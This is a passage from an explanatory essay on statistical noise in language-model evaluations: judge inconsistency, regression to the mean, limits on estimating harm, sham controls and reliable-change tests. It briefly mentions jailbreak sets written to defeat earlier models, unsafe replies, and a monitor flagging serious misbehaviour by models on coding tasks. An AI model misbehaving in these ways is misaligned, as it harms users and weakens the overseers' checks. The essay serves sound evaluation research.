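When a second model grades the answers, its inconsistency adds to the noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two fixed answers to a question was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The rate was no more than about 5% for half of the questions, but it exceeded 20% for 28% of them. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality and varied their order, so the 13.6% also includes any preference for whichever answer came first. At temperature zero the judges were more consistent, but not perfectly.

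A judge can label identical text inconsistently even when grading refusals, which is usually easier than choosing between two good essays. *The Instability of Safety* measured this inconsistency by looking only at prompts where a model had produced exactly the same text five times. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for one of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%) and for nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%). A judge that is reliable on one model's answers may therefore be much less reliable on another's.

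How consistently a judge grades also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When grading one set of open-ended conversations, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51, both well below the usual standard of 0.8. The best judge came close to 0.8 when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source.

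*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, scored identical outputs three times and found that the average scores barely changed. This is reassuring only for claims about the average. Kaplan separated the noise from the model being tested from the noise from the judge, and found that most of it came from the model. In that setup, adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

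The formula p(1 − p) also accounts for flips caused by the judge, provided that p is the chance that the model gives an answer and the judge passes it. A judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no flips.

### The seed of a training run

Fine-tuning adds another source of noise, because the resulting model depends partly on the training seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two copies of a model that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions. That is the smallest overlap possible at that score, so the example is a worst case and may not be typical.

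A new training seed can shift many items at once, whereas resampling tokens affects each item separately. Running one trained copy a hundred times measures that copy precisely, but testing a claim about the training method requires several copies trained with different seeds.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variation in a model's scores into two parts. Prediction noise arises because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains one particular set of questions, and another equally good set might have been easier or harder. The two add up:

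total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

For pass-or-fail items, the prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) across items, where p is an item's probability of passing. This is also the share of items we should expect to pass in one run and fail in the next. The data variance is the variance of p across items. Three tests of 1,000 items, all with an average score of 80%, show how the split between the two variances can differ.

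| Pass probabilities | Data variance | Prediction variance | Expected losses in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 160 |
| Half 1.0, half 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 120 |
| 800 at 1.0, 200 at 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.16 each time, so we should expect an unchanged model with an 80% average to lose at most 160. We can't tell from the average score alone where between 0 and 160 the true figure lies.

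Before-and-after evaluations use the same questions twice, so we can subtract the two scores on each question and average the differences. This paired comparison cancels out most of the variation in difficulty, because a hard question is hard both times. The remaining data noise comes from the intervention helping some questions more than others, so there is none if the model has not changed.

Wang compared many pairs of models and found that paired prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, was usually larger than paired data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The balance depends on temperature. In one test of code understanding, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2.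 Wang used only tests with correct answers to score against, so the finding may not carry over to refusals or sycophancy.

Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by running each item several times and averaging the results. Averaging K runs per item divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also warns that, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so evaluators still have to decide how large a difference matters.

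For a claim about one item, only prediction noise matters, because the item isn't sampled from a larger pool. Finding out whether that item got worse requires running it repeatedly, and adding other items doesn't help. With 1,000 items at p = 0.8 and one run each before and after, the standard error of the mean change is √(2 × 0.16 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. With 100,000 items it falls to about 0.2 points, but each item still has only two results, and an unchanged item still has a 16% chance of appearing to get worse.

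If a claim about the mean covers only the prompts in the test, prediction noise is again all that matters. Evaluators usually want to know how the model will behave on similar prompts they did not test, so they also have to allow for the noise that comes from the choice of prompts.

### What a rerun control has to match

A rerun control is useful only if it contains the same sources of noise as the comparison it is checking. If the "before" and "after" runs are three months apart, a control run on the first afternoon will miss any unannounced update in between. It is safer to run the changed and unchanged models side by side, on the same hardware and with the same judge. Agents that browse the web or query live databases need further precautions. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that fixing a random seed can't keep a web page from changing, and suggest replaying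 recorded responses from the agent's tools.

The intervention can also change the noise. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed the scores at more than half the positions when passages were 256 tokens long, and at none when they were 512. A system prompt lengthens every input, so it could increase or reduce the rounding noise whatever instructions it contains.

A well-matched control provides a baseline for the number of losses, but subtracting that baseline does not give the number of items that got worse. Suppose an intervention lowers the pass probability of all 1,000 items from 0.8 to 0.7. The expected number of losses is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 240, against 160 in the control. The difference is only 80, although all 1,000 items got worse.

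## How does choosing prompts by their past results create false change?

The calculations so far assumed that evaluators rerun every item. Developers often rerun only the prompts that a model has failed, because those are the ones they want to fix. Some of those failures were bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run, so the model will usually do better on the same prompts even if nobody has changed it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to score closer to average the next time.

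### Galton's tall parents

The word "regression" comes from a Latin root meaning "going back", and Francis Galton was the first to use it in statistics (Bland and Altman, *Regression towards the mean*, 1994). In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton compared the heights of 930 adults with the average height of their two parents. Parents three inches above the population average had children only about two inches above it. Short parents had children who were less short than they were, in the same proportion.

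When two measurements are imperfectly correlated, cases selected for extreme values of one tend to be closer to average on the other. Galton thought the children of unusually tall or short parents were closer to average height because they also inherit from remote ancestors, whose average height is that of the general population. But he also found that men three inches above average had parents only about one inch above it. Sons don't pass their height back to their parents, so inheritance can't explain this. The population need not become more uniform, because ordinary couples are so numerous that they produce many of the exceptional children.

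If a clinic treats everyone who has a high blood pressure reading and measures them again a month later, the average will probably fall even if the treatment does nothing. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, warns that this effect can make natural variation look like real change. The effect is more noticeable when measurement error is large and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first reading. Both conditions hold when a developer runs a model once on each prompt and then retests the failures.

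### The effect on pass-or-fail items

Let q be the chance that an item fails a run, which is one minus its pass probability. If the model has not changed, the item fails both the screening run and the next run with probability q × q. Adding this up over all items, and dividing by the number expected to fail the screen, gives

share of failures that fail again = Σq² ÷ Σq = m + V ÷ m,

where m is the average of q across items and V is its variance.

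Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe reply. In one screening run, about 100 fail. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt that has no effect, then reruns those 100 prompts. About ten fail, so the sentence seems to have removed 90% of the problem. If the developer had instead rerun the 900 prompts that passed, about 90 would have failed, and the same sentence would seem to have caused those failures. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts would have produced about 100 failures, the same as before.

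The false change is smaller when prompts differ in how likely they are to fail. If 500 prompts have a 2% chance of failing and 500 have a 50% chance, about 260 fail the screen, nearly all from the second group. About 125 of those 260 fail again when retested, so an intervention that does nothing appears to remove about half of the failures.

| Chance of failing | Fail the screen | Fail the screen and fail again | Pass the screen, then fail |
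|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 500 at 2%, 500 at 50% | 260 | 125 | 135 |
| 100 at 100%, 900 at 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The amount of regression depends on the share of total variance that comes from real differences between prompts. That share is r = V ÷ m(1 − m), the counterpart of a questionnaire's reliability and of Galton's two-thirds. Prompts that fail the screen keep, on average, a fraction r of their distance from the mean. In the second row, r is about 0.30, so the failures start 74 points above the average failure rate of 26%, keep about 22 of those points, and then fail 48% of the time. In the first row, r is zero and none of the difference remains, while in the last row r is one and there is no regression.

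### Prompts with a clean record

Selecting prompts that passed makes an unchanged model appear to get worse, and a handful of extra runs doesn't eliminate the effect. A prompt with failure probability q passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. At q = 2%, it has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of requests that a model should mostly refuse, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe reply in the shorter run, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one in the longer run. The share of all replies that were unsafe was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. Gemma 3n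 E4B was much safer, with 0.63% unsafe replies in both runs, but 214 of the 5,610 prompts with no unsafe reply in its shorter run (3.8%) also produced at least one in the longer run.

Nobody had changed either model, but a developer who had fine-tuned Qwen between the two runs could have blamed the training for all 790. The count is higher than an ordinary before-and-after comparison would likely show, because each prompt had 30 times as many chances to fail the second time. Some of the failures may also be the judge's mistakes. It agreed with a human grader on 80% of a sample of 200 replies. If it wrongly flagged just one safe reply in a thousand, 14% of safe prompts would have at least one failure over 150 runs. The low count for Gemma suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Gemma's replies.

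A few prompts also appeared to improve. Qwen failed 771 prompts in the short run but passed seven of them on all 150 attempts in the longer one. Gemma failed 84 in the short run and passed eight of them on all 150 attempts.

### Test sets made from failures

Alignment work often selects prompts by their past results, usually because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. OpenAI, for example, built its Production Benchmarks around conversations where its existing models fell short. Anyone who reused those original replies as the baseline would see some false improvement, even if the intervention did nothing.

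OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. In the results table of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the scores for older models come from their latest versions. GPT-5.1 Thinking avoided an unsafe reply on 71% of the harassment prompts and 99% of the nonviolent crime prompts. Scores that high would be surprising if they came from the failures that put the prompts in the set. The evidence is indirect, because a reply can fall short without being unsafe, and OpenAI doesn't specify which model's failures led to which prompts.

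The same document describes a test on conversations where users of earlier models had reported a factual error, so the original replies were almost certain to contain one. GPT-5.5's replies contained an error only 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, which suggests that GPT-5.4 wrote new replies for the test. The improvement would probably have looked much larger if GPT-5.5 had been compared with the original replies.

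Rescoring the old model leaves another bias in place. In the example with two groups of prompts, suppose a second model also fails half the time on 500 prompts and 2% of the time on the rest, but its weak prompts are unrelated to the first model's. Over all 1,000 prompts the two are equally safe. On the 260 that the first model failed, a new run gives about 125 failures for the first model and 68 for the second. The second model looks nearly twice as safe, and rerunning both models will not close the gap, because the prompts were chosen for the first model's failures. The bias should be smaller when the second model is the first with a new system prompt, since the two will share most of their weak points.

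One evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a clear example. It uses a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse less often than GPT-6 Astra on this set, and OpenAI calls their lower scores "expected" because the prompts were written against earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, but that attacker had also targeted older models. Astra also did better on a second test, which is stronger evidence of an improvement because the attackers adjust their approach to whichever model they face.

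Collections of old jailbreaks are also prone to regression to the mean. An attack that works one time in ten enters the collection when it succeeds. When the developer tries it once on the next version, it will probably fail, even if nobody has fixed the weakness.

Some benchmark papers have tried to measure how much their item selection affects scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in 30 languages, keeps items that at least two of five models got wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on these items and 0.94 on a reference set of 541 others. The reference set, which was meant to be free of adversarial selection, includes only items that at most one of the five models got wrong. This selects for success, so the score on unselected items probably lies between the two.

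Selection can also happen after the evaluation, when someone reports only the prompts whose scores fell the most. Suppose a model passes each of 1,000 prompts half the time, and an evaluator runs each prompt ten times before and ten times after an intervention that does nothing. About one prompt should fall by seven or more passes by chance, for instance from nine out of ten to two. If a report showed only that prompt's two scores, they would look like convincing evidence of damage.

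### Plotting change against the baseline

The same error can arise when evaluators keep every prompt. To see whether an intervention helps the prompts where the model was weak and harms those where it was strong, they may plot each prompt's change against its baseline score. The change is the later score minus the baseline, so a prompt that was lucky in the first runs gets both a high baseline and a low change. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation, calls this mathematical coupling.

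In the last example, about 55 of the 1,000 prompts will pass at least eight of their first ten runs by luck, averaging 8.2 passes. Another 55 or so will pass two or fewer. Both groups average five passes in the next ten runs, so the graph slopes steeply downwards even though every prompt has the same pass probability throughout. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares model versions and reports that items with low baseline accuracy mostly improved while items with high baseline accuracy mostly deteriorated, which it attributes partly to regression to the mean.

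Bland and Altman, in *Comparing methods of measurement*, worked out how large the false slope should be. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between the baseline and the change is

−√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2).

When the two sets of scores are unrelated, this comes to −0.71, so *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after stroke, treats −0.71 rather than zero as the result expected by chance in that case. Bland and Altman also give an example with real data, the blood pressure of 200 people measured at the arm and at the finger. The difference between the readings (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. The difference therefore seems to shrink or grow as blood pressure rises, depending on which reading is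 on the horizontal axis.

One recommended method, which goes back to the statistician Oldham, is to plot the difference against the average of the two measurements. This removes the false slope when the two scores are equally noisy. It can fail when one score is much noisier than the other, as when an evaluator runs each prompt 40 times before an intervention and only five times after it. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a simulation study, found that Oldham's method usually did not recover the true correlation between baseline and change. Blomqvist's method, which corrects for the known size of the measurement error, was right on average, but only when researchers had the correct size. An easier option for evaluators of language models is to sort prompts into weak and strong using one set of baseline runs, then calculate the change from a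 second set of baseline runs.

### Remedies and their limits

The basic remedy is to discard the screening results, run the unchanged model again on the selected prompts, and use the new scores as the baseline for the intervention. In the first example, the model would then show about ten failures in 100 both with and without the useless system prompt.

A fresh baseline doesn't make the prompts representative. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) chose its harder task families by testing Claude Sonnet 5 on a few trial problems and keeping the families it often got wrong. The researchers then generated new problems for the evaluation, but caution that new draws "do not undo the model-informed choice of families". A fresh baseline also can't show what happened to the prompts that the selection left out. A set of past failures omits most of what a model does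 well, which is where an intervention has the most room to make things worse. To count deterioration, evaluators also need a random sample of the prompts that passed, with a fresh baseline for those prompts.

Fresh scores correct the average, but individual prompts will still flip. In the example with two groups, a second rerun of the 260 selected prompts on the unchanged model would produce about 63 losses and 63 gains. The loss rate is 24%, compared with 13% across the full set of 1,000, because the screen mostly picked prompts near even odds. A rerun control therefore has to cover the selected prompts, since a control on the whole benchmark would underestimate the noise among them and make some of it look like harm. Even a control on the selected prompts doesn't show which losses are noise.

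Another approach is to choose prompts without regard to their past results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model and generated the next reply with a new one. OpenAI applied this method to 54,218 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, generating new replies from both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Regression to the mean can't explain that gap, because both sets of replies were new and OpenAI had not chosen the tasks by their past results.

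Rerunning the old model also guards against flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, the rates differed from those in the same model's real traffic, so comparing a simulated new model with the old model's real replies would have been misleading. But unselected conversations contain few failures. More than 54,000 tasks produced only 107 serious flags across the two models, too few to learn much about any particular kind of task.

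Evaluators who list the prompts that got worst can select them with one set of runs and measure the change with another. With ten runs before the intervention and ten after, they might pick the prompts that fell most in the first five of each and report the change in the other five. The luck that put a prompt on the list then doesn't affect the reported change, but that change is based on half as many runs. Separate runs don't help with an error that recurs every time, such as a judge that always misreads the same prompt. The second set of runs also works only once, because an evaluator who uses it to shorten the list has selected on those runs as well.

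If no further runs are possible, evaluators can shrink each score towards the group average:

estimate = group average + r × (observed score − group average).

Galton did much the same when he used a device of weights and pulleys to predict children's heights from their parents' heights. In the example with two groups, where r is 0.30 after one run, a prompt that failed gets an estimated failure rate of 48% and a prompt that passed gets 18%. Both figures are right on average, but no individual prompt has either rate.

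With more runs, the formula can be wrong even on average. After five runs, r rises to 0.68, and the formula estimates a 76% failure rate for a prompt that failed all five, although no prompt in the set fails more than half the time. The formula works best when true rates are spread smoothly around the average, but the rates in this set fall into two clusters.

The result also depends on which group's average each prompt is shrunk towards. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked Qwen's clean prompts by predicted risk, using their wording and meaning and the results of other prompts. In the riskiest tenth, 40.8% failed in the long run, against 16.0% overall. Shrinking every clean prompt towards one average would have hidden that difference. It would also understate the change in any prompt that an intervention had really damaged, because the formula treats an unusually large drop as mostly luck.

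## How can we tell that the intervention made an item worse?

A patient who feels worse after therapy might have felt just as bad without it, as many untreated patients do. To show that the therapy made the patient worse, we would need to know how the same patient would have felt over the same months without it. But each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and a study can record only one of them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

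In *Responder despondency* (2014), the medical statistician Stephen Senn uses two graphs to illustrate why a trial doesn't show the effect on each patient. The first shows an imaginary trial in which every patient has two points, one on placebo and one on the drug, with the same gap for everybody. For the second, Senn randomly erases one of each patient's points, leaving what a real trial would record. We can still estimate the average gap from the remaining points, but we can no longer see each patient's gap. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) argues that average effects are popular because researchers can estimate them, but that doctors need to know the effect on each patient.

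### How many people could a treatment have harmed?

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) defines the fraction negatively affected (FNA) as the share of people who would succeed without the treatment and fail with it. A trial can't measure this share, but the success rates with and without the treatment put limits on it.

Suppose 60% of patients succeed untreated and 65% succeed with treatment. Anyone the treatment harms must be among the 35% who fail with it, so it can't have harmed more than 35%. It may have harmed nobody, if all it did was turn 5% of patients from failures into successes. With success rates p₀ untreated and p₁ treated, the general rule is

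max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ FNA ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

At the upper limit, the treatment harms 35% of patients and helps 40%. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of 60% and 65% more precise, but the share harmed could still be anything from 0 to 35%. The same arithmetic gave the upper limit of 270 lost prompts out of 1,000 in the earlier example, but there an evaluator could count the actual losses by comparing the two runs prompt by prompt.

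Kallus considers the experiments that websites run on their users. Suppose half the users shown the old page click on something, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new page may have affected nobody, or it may have persuaded everyone who wouldn't have clicked to do so and put off everyone who would have. Kallus is right that we can't call a change harmless just because its average effect is zero, but a zero average isn't evidence of harm either.

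Background variables can narrow the range if we work out the limits separately for each recognisable group and then average them. In this invented example, half the patients are young and half are old.

| | Succeed untreated | Succeed treated | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Old | 30% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 65% | 5% | 25% |

The overall success rates haven't changed, but the possible range for the share harmed has shrunk from 0–35% to 5–25%. The lower limit is now above zero because treatment reduced the success rate among the young, so it must have harmed some of them.

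Kallus applied the method to a French trial that compared ways of helping unemployed people. Replacing private job counselling with public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero until background variables were included, which raised it above zero even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. But the variables narrowed the range only a little, and the method can't identify the people harmed.

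The fraction negatively affected also includes patients who fail through bad luck even though treatment improved their chances. Suppose treatment raises every patient's chance of success from 60% to 65%, and each patient's outcome with treatment is independent of their outcome without it. Then 0.60 × 0.35 = 21% of patients would succeed untreated but fail when treated.

### Giving each patient both treatments twice

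Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 patients who each try a new treatment once. It works for 700 of them. With only one attempt per patient, we can't tell whether the treatment always works for those 700 and never for the rest, or works 70% of the time for everyone.

A crossover trial measures each patient under both treatments, one after the other in random order, but the difference between the two measurements combines the effect of the treatment with ordinary variation from one occasion to the next. Senn's example compares two asthma drugs by how much air a patient can breathe out in one second. A difference of 200 ml would matter clinically. Suppose the better drug adds exactly 250 ml for every patient, and single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 141 ml,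 and 36% of patients will show a benefit of less than 200 ml. By the same calculation, about 4% will appear to do worse on the better drug.

Researchers have mistaken chance variation for harm. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol, 9.8% of patients died on placebo and 7.2% on the drug, but at 10 of the 31 trial centres, more patients died on the drug than on placebo. Horwitz and colleagues took this as a sign that the drug might harm some patients. Senn and Harrell reanalysed the data and found no more variation between centres than chance would produce. With so few deaths at each centre, we should expect about ten centres to show such a reversal.

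Senn's solution is to run the crossover again on the same patients. Suppose 24 of 32 asthma patients gain at least 200 ml from the better drug the first time. If response is a lasting feature of the patient, the same 24 will gain that much the second time. If it is pure chance, about 18 will gain that much both times, 12 once and two neither time. Statisticians use the term "patient-by-treatment interaction" for the part of the effect that differs consistently between patients.

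In one such trial, 26 healthy volunteers took a generic and a brand-name version of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, then repeated the comparison. For 18 of them, the group's average from the first round predicted their second result better than their own first result did (Senn 2018, *Evidence Based or Person-centred?*). Senn concedes that this is an extreme case, since the two versions probably had the same relative effect in everyone. But in *Mastering variation* (2016), Senn also concludes that the common belief in a strong personal element of response lacks sound statistical evidence across medicine in general.

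Repeated crossovers can also find real differences. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a Swedish trial that scheduled each patient to take four drugs, two of them twice. Across 1,468 treatment periods in 270 people, some patients consistently responded better to one drug than to another. Matching each patient to the right drug could lower systolic blood pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average. The trial compared the drugs with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them raised anyone's blood pressure.

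In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, the plan for that trial, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) call such designs "surprisingly rarely used". The length of treatment, 47 to 59 weeks for each patient, may explain why. The design also generally requires a long-term condition and a treatment whose effects are reversible, according to Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016) in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*.

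Psychotherapy rarely meets the second requirement. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, point out that repeated crossovers rely on each treatment wearing off completely before the next begins, which may not be a reasonable assumption for psychological therapies. A patient who has learned to question anxious thoughts can't unlearn the habit in time for the control period, and therapists want the habit to last.

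### What can the spread of outcomes reveal?

Ordinary trials contain some indirect evidence about individual effects. If a drug lowers every patient's depression score by two points, the average falls but the spread of scores stays the same. If it helps some patients a great deal and others hardly at all, the spread will usually grow. Bergin reasoned in much the same way when he noticed that treated patients' outcomes were more scattered.

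*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) compared the spread of scores on antidepressants and on placebo in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the two standard deviations was 0.98 for final scores (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes since the start of treatment (0.99 to 1.02). None of the 19 drugs showed a clear difference in spread. Munkholm and colleagues conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

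The data are good evidence against very large differences in the drug's effect between patients, but the average effect is so small that modest differences would be enough for some patients to get worse. In the study's simulation, the drug lowers scores by two points on average, and scores have a standard deviation of eight. If the standard deviation on the drug were 1.02 times that on placebo, individual effects could have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, assuming the effects were unrelated to how patients would do on placebo. If the effects also followed a normal curve, about 11% of patients would do worse on the drug than on placebo, most of them only slightly.

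Equal spreads can also conceal larger differences, because

variance on drug = variance on placebo + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of effects and placebo scores.

The covariance is negative if the patients who would do worst on placebo gain the most from the drug. Suppose individual effects have a standard deviation of four points and a correlation of −0.25 with placebo scores. The last two terms then cancel exactly and the ratio is 1.00, yet 31% of patients do worse on the drug. Munkholm and colleagues recognise that the terms could cancel but consider it unlikely. A correlation of −0.25 isn't strange, but it would be quite a coincidence for the terms to cancel so closely for so many drugs.

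For single pass-or-fail results, the method doesn't work at all, because the average success rate alone determines the spread.

### Running a model under both conditions

Language models avoid most of these difficulties. An evaluator can give a model the same prompt with and without a new system prompt, starting a fresh conversation each time, so no treatment has to wear off. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 simulate people answering a Bank of England survey. They could observe the same simulated person with and without a piece of information about prices, which is impossible with a real respondent.

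If an item passes 36 of 40 runs without the new system prompt and 24 of 40 with it, its estimated pass probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. This is in effect a crossover trial repeated 40 times, provided the evaluator mixes the two kinds of run in random order. Testing 1,000 items this way takes 80,000 runs, while the Swedish researchers allowed nearly five years for fewer than 2,000 treatment periods. Senn's warning about trusting individual results also matters less with more runs, because an item's own record eventually predicts its future results better than the average of all items does.

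We can use this method to measure how an item changed, but not to identify which individual answers got worse. Each answer is a separate random draw, so we can't match an answer from after the intervention to a particular one from before it. If an item's pass probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65, we can say that the item improved, but not that any particular answer got better or worse.

Fixing the random seed pairs each answer before the intervention with one after it, but the pairing is arbitrary. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns a passing answer if the number is below 0.60 before the intervention, or below 0.65 after it. If the same numbers are reused, no pass turns into a fail. But if the software lists the failing answer first after the intervention, numbers above 0.35 give a pass. The pass probability is still 0.65, yet every number below 0.35 now turns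 a pass into a fail. The apparent share of harmed answers rises from 0 to 35%, the same limits as in the clinical example, because of a detail that makes no difference to users. It is therefore better to count an item as harmed when its pass probability falls than to compare individual answers.

Long conversations are harder to repeat. If a new system prompt changes the model's second reply, the user may ask something different next, and by the tenth turn the conversation may have little in common with the original. An evaluator can replay a recorded conversation up to a certain point and compare the next reply under both conditions, but this misses effects that build up over several turns. The evaluator can also run the whole conversation many times with a simulated user, though it may not react as a person would.

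A deployed system may also store memories, send emails or change files. Evaluators can restore a saved copy of the system and its files, but they can't do the same for its users. Someone who has received bad advice can't go back and receive the old model's advice instead. When studying effects on real users, a developer is in the same position as a doctor running a trial, and may have only the limits that Kallus describes.

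Fine-tuned copies of a model also differ from one training seed to the next, so a developer can attribute a decline on an item to the training data or method only if it appears in several copies trained with different seeds.

### Was it the content of the intervention?

Suppose a system prompt telling the model not to flatter users lowers its pass probability on a medical question. The cause may be the instruction, the extra length, or the mere presence of a system prompt. Medical researchers deal with this problem by giving the control group a sham treatment that resembles the real one but lacks its active ingredient. For a system prompt, the sham would be an irrelevant text of the same length and format.

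Comparisons with sham interventions have overturned some apparent successes. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small language model trained only on French. Placing a French–English word list before English test questions seemed to raise its scores by five to nine percentage points, but part of that gain came from a change in the answer format. With the format held constant, the word list raised scores by 2.33 points and a list of unrelated entries raised them by 2.60, so the content of the list did not explain the gain.

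It is hard to design a sham that has no effect of its own. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that don't exist. The researchers compared it with a placeholder of roughly equal length, which produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the models' internal activity. This suggests the reminder's content mattered. But on some tasks the placeholder told the model to consider both groups, which might itself reduce the error.

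A sham intervention may also do harm. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) used a sham prompt that told simulated people to describe their feelings in detail without looking for solutions. If that made them worse, a real intervention that did nothing would look helpful by comparison.

Evaluators should therefore test the untouched model as well. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) requires an intervention to beat the untouched model first and the sham second. The study gave small code-writing models four attempts at each problem. On 40 difficult problems, the models solved 10 when prompts contained information about earlier errors and 12 when prompts had the same structure but lacked that information. In a fine-tuning test, models trained on real error information solved eight problems, as did the untouched models. Models trained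 on a sham version, which matched the errors to the wrong problems, solved 10. These numbers are too small to show that the real and sham versions work equally well, and İşcan doesn't claim that they do.

The same three-way comparison can help to explain losses on individual items, as these invented pass probabilities show.

| Item | Untouched | Sham prompt | Real prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
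| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | The content did the damage |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Any prompt of this length and format does the damage |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | The content made up for damage from the format |

Items A and B both count as worse, because a user gets a worse answer whatever the cause. Subtracting the sham's losses from the total would wrongly leave out item B. The sham is useful for deciding what to fix. Rewording the instruction might repair item A, but item B probably needs a shorter prompt or none at all.

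For a steering vector, the sham is a random direction of the same strength. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes how readily a model refuses requests by rotating its internal activity in a plane defined by two directions. With two random directions, five of the six models showed little or no steering effect, so the changes in refusal seem to depend on the chosen directions, at least in those five. But a random direction that doesn't affect refusals could still damage arithmetic or factual answers, so to count losses, evaluators need to run the sham on the full set of items. They should also use several random directions, since any one of them might be unusually harmless.

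For fine-tuning, the developer can train sham copies on neutral data, with the same number of examples and the same settings, and use several seeds for both the real and the sham copies. With three copies of each, even if the two kinds of data have the same effect on an item, all three real copies will score below all three sham copies about one time in 20, or about 50 false alarms in a test of 1,000 items. With five copies of each, the chance falls to one in 252, or about four false alarms.

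## How is a reliably worse item identified, and how many do model updates produce?

If a model passes an item in nine of ten runs before an intervention and in six of ten after it, its performance on that item may have worsened, or the drop may be due to chance. An evaluator with thousands of these records needs a rule for deciding which declines to treat as real. The rule could be an adaptation of the Reliable Change Index from psychotherapy, a separate significance test on each item, or one statistical model fitted to all the items together. The same record can count as deterioration under one rule and as noise under another, so a deterioration rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

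### Applying the Reliable Change Index to pass rates

In *Beyond the Mean* (April 2026), the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli adapted the index to compare versions of a language model. The adaptation replaces each patient with an item, and the patient's questionnaire score with the item's pass rate over ten runs.

1. Run every item ten times on the old version and ten times on the new one.
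2. Estimate the reliability of each version's pass rates. Cacioli split the ten runs at random into two halves, checked how well the halves agreed across items, and repeated this 1,000 times.
3. Turn each reliability into a standard error of measurement with the clinical formula, and combine the two: S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
4. Divide each item's change in pass rate by S_diff. A result below −1.96 counts as reliable deterioration, and one above +1.96 as reliable improvement.

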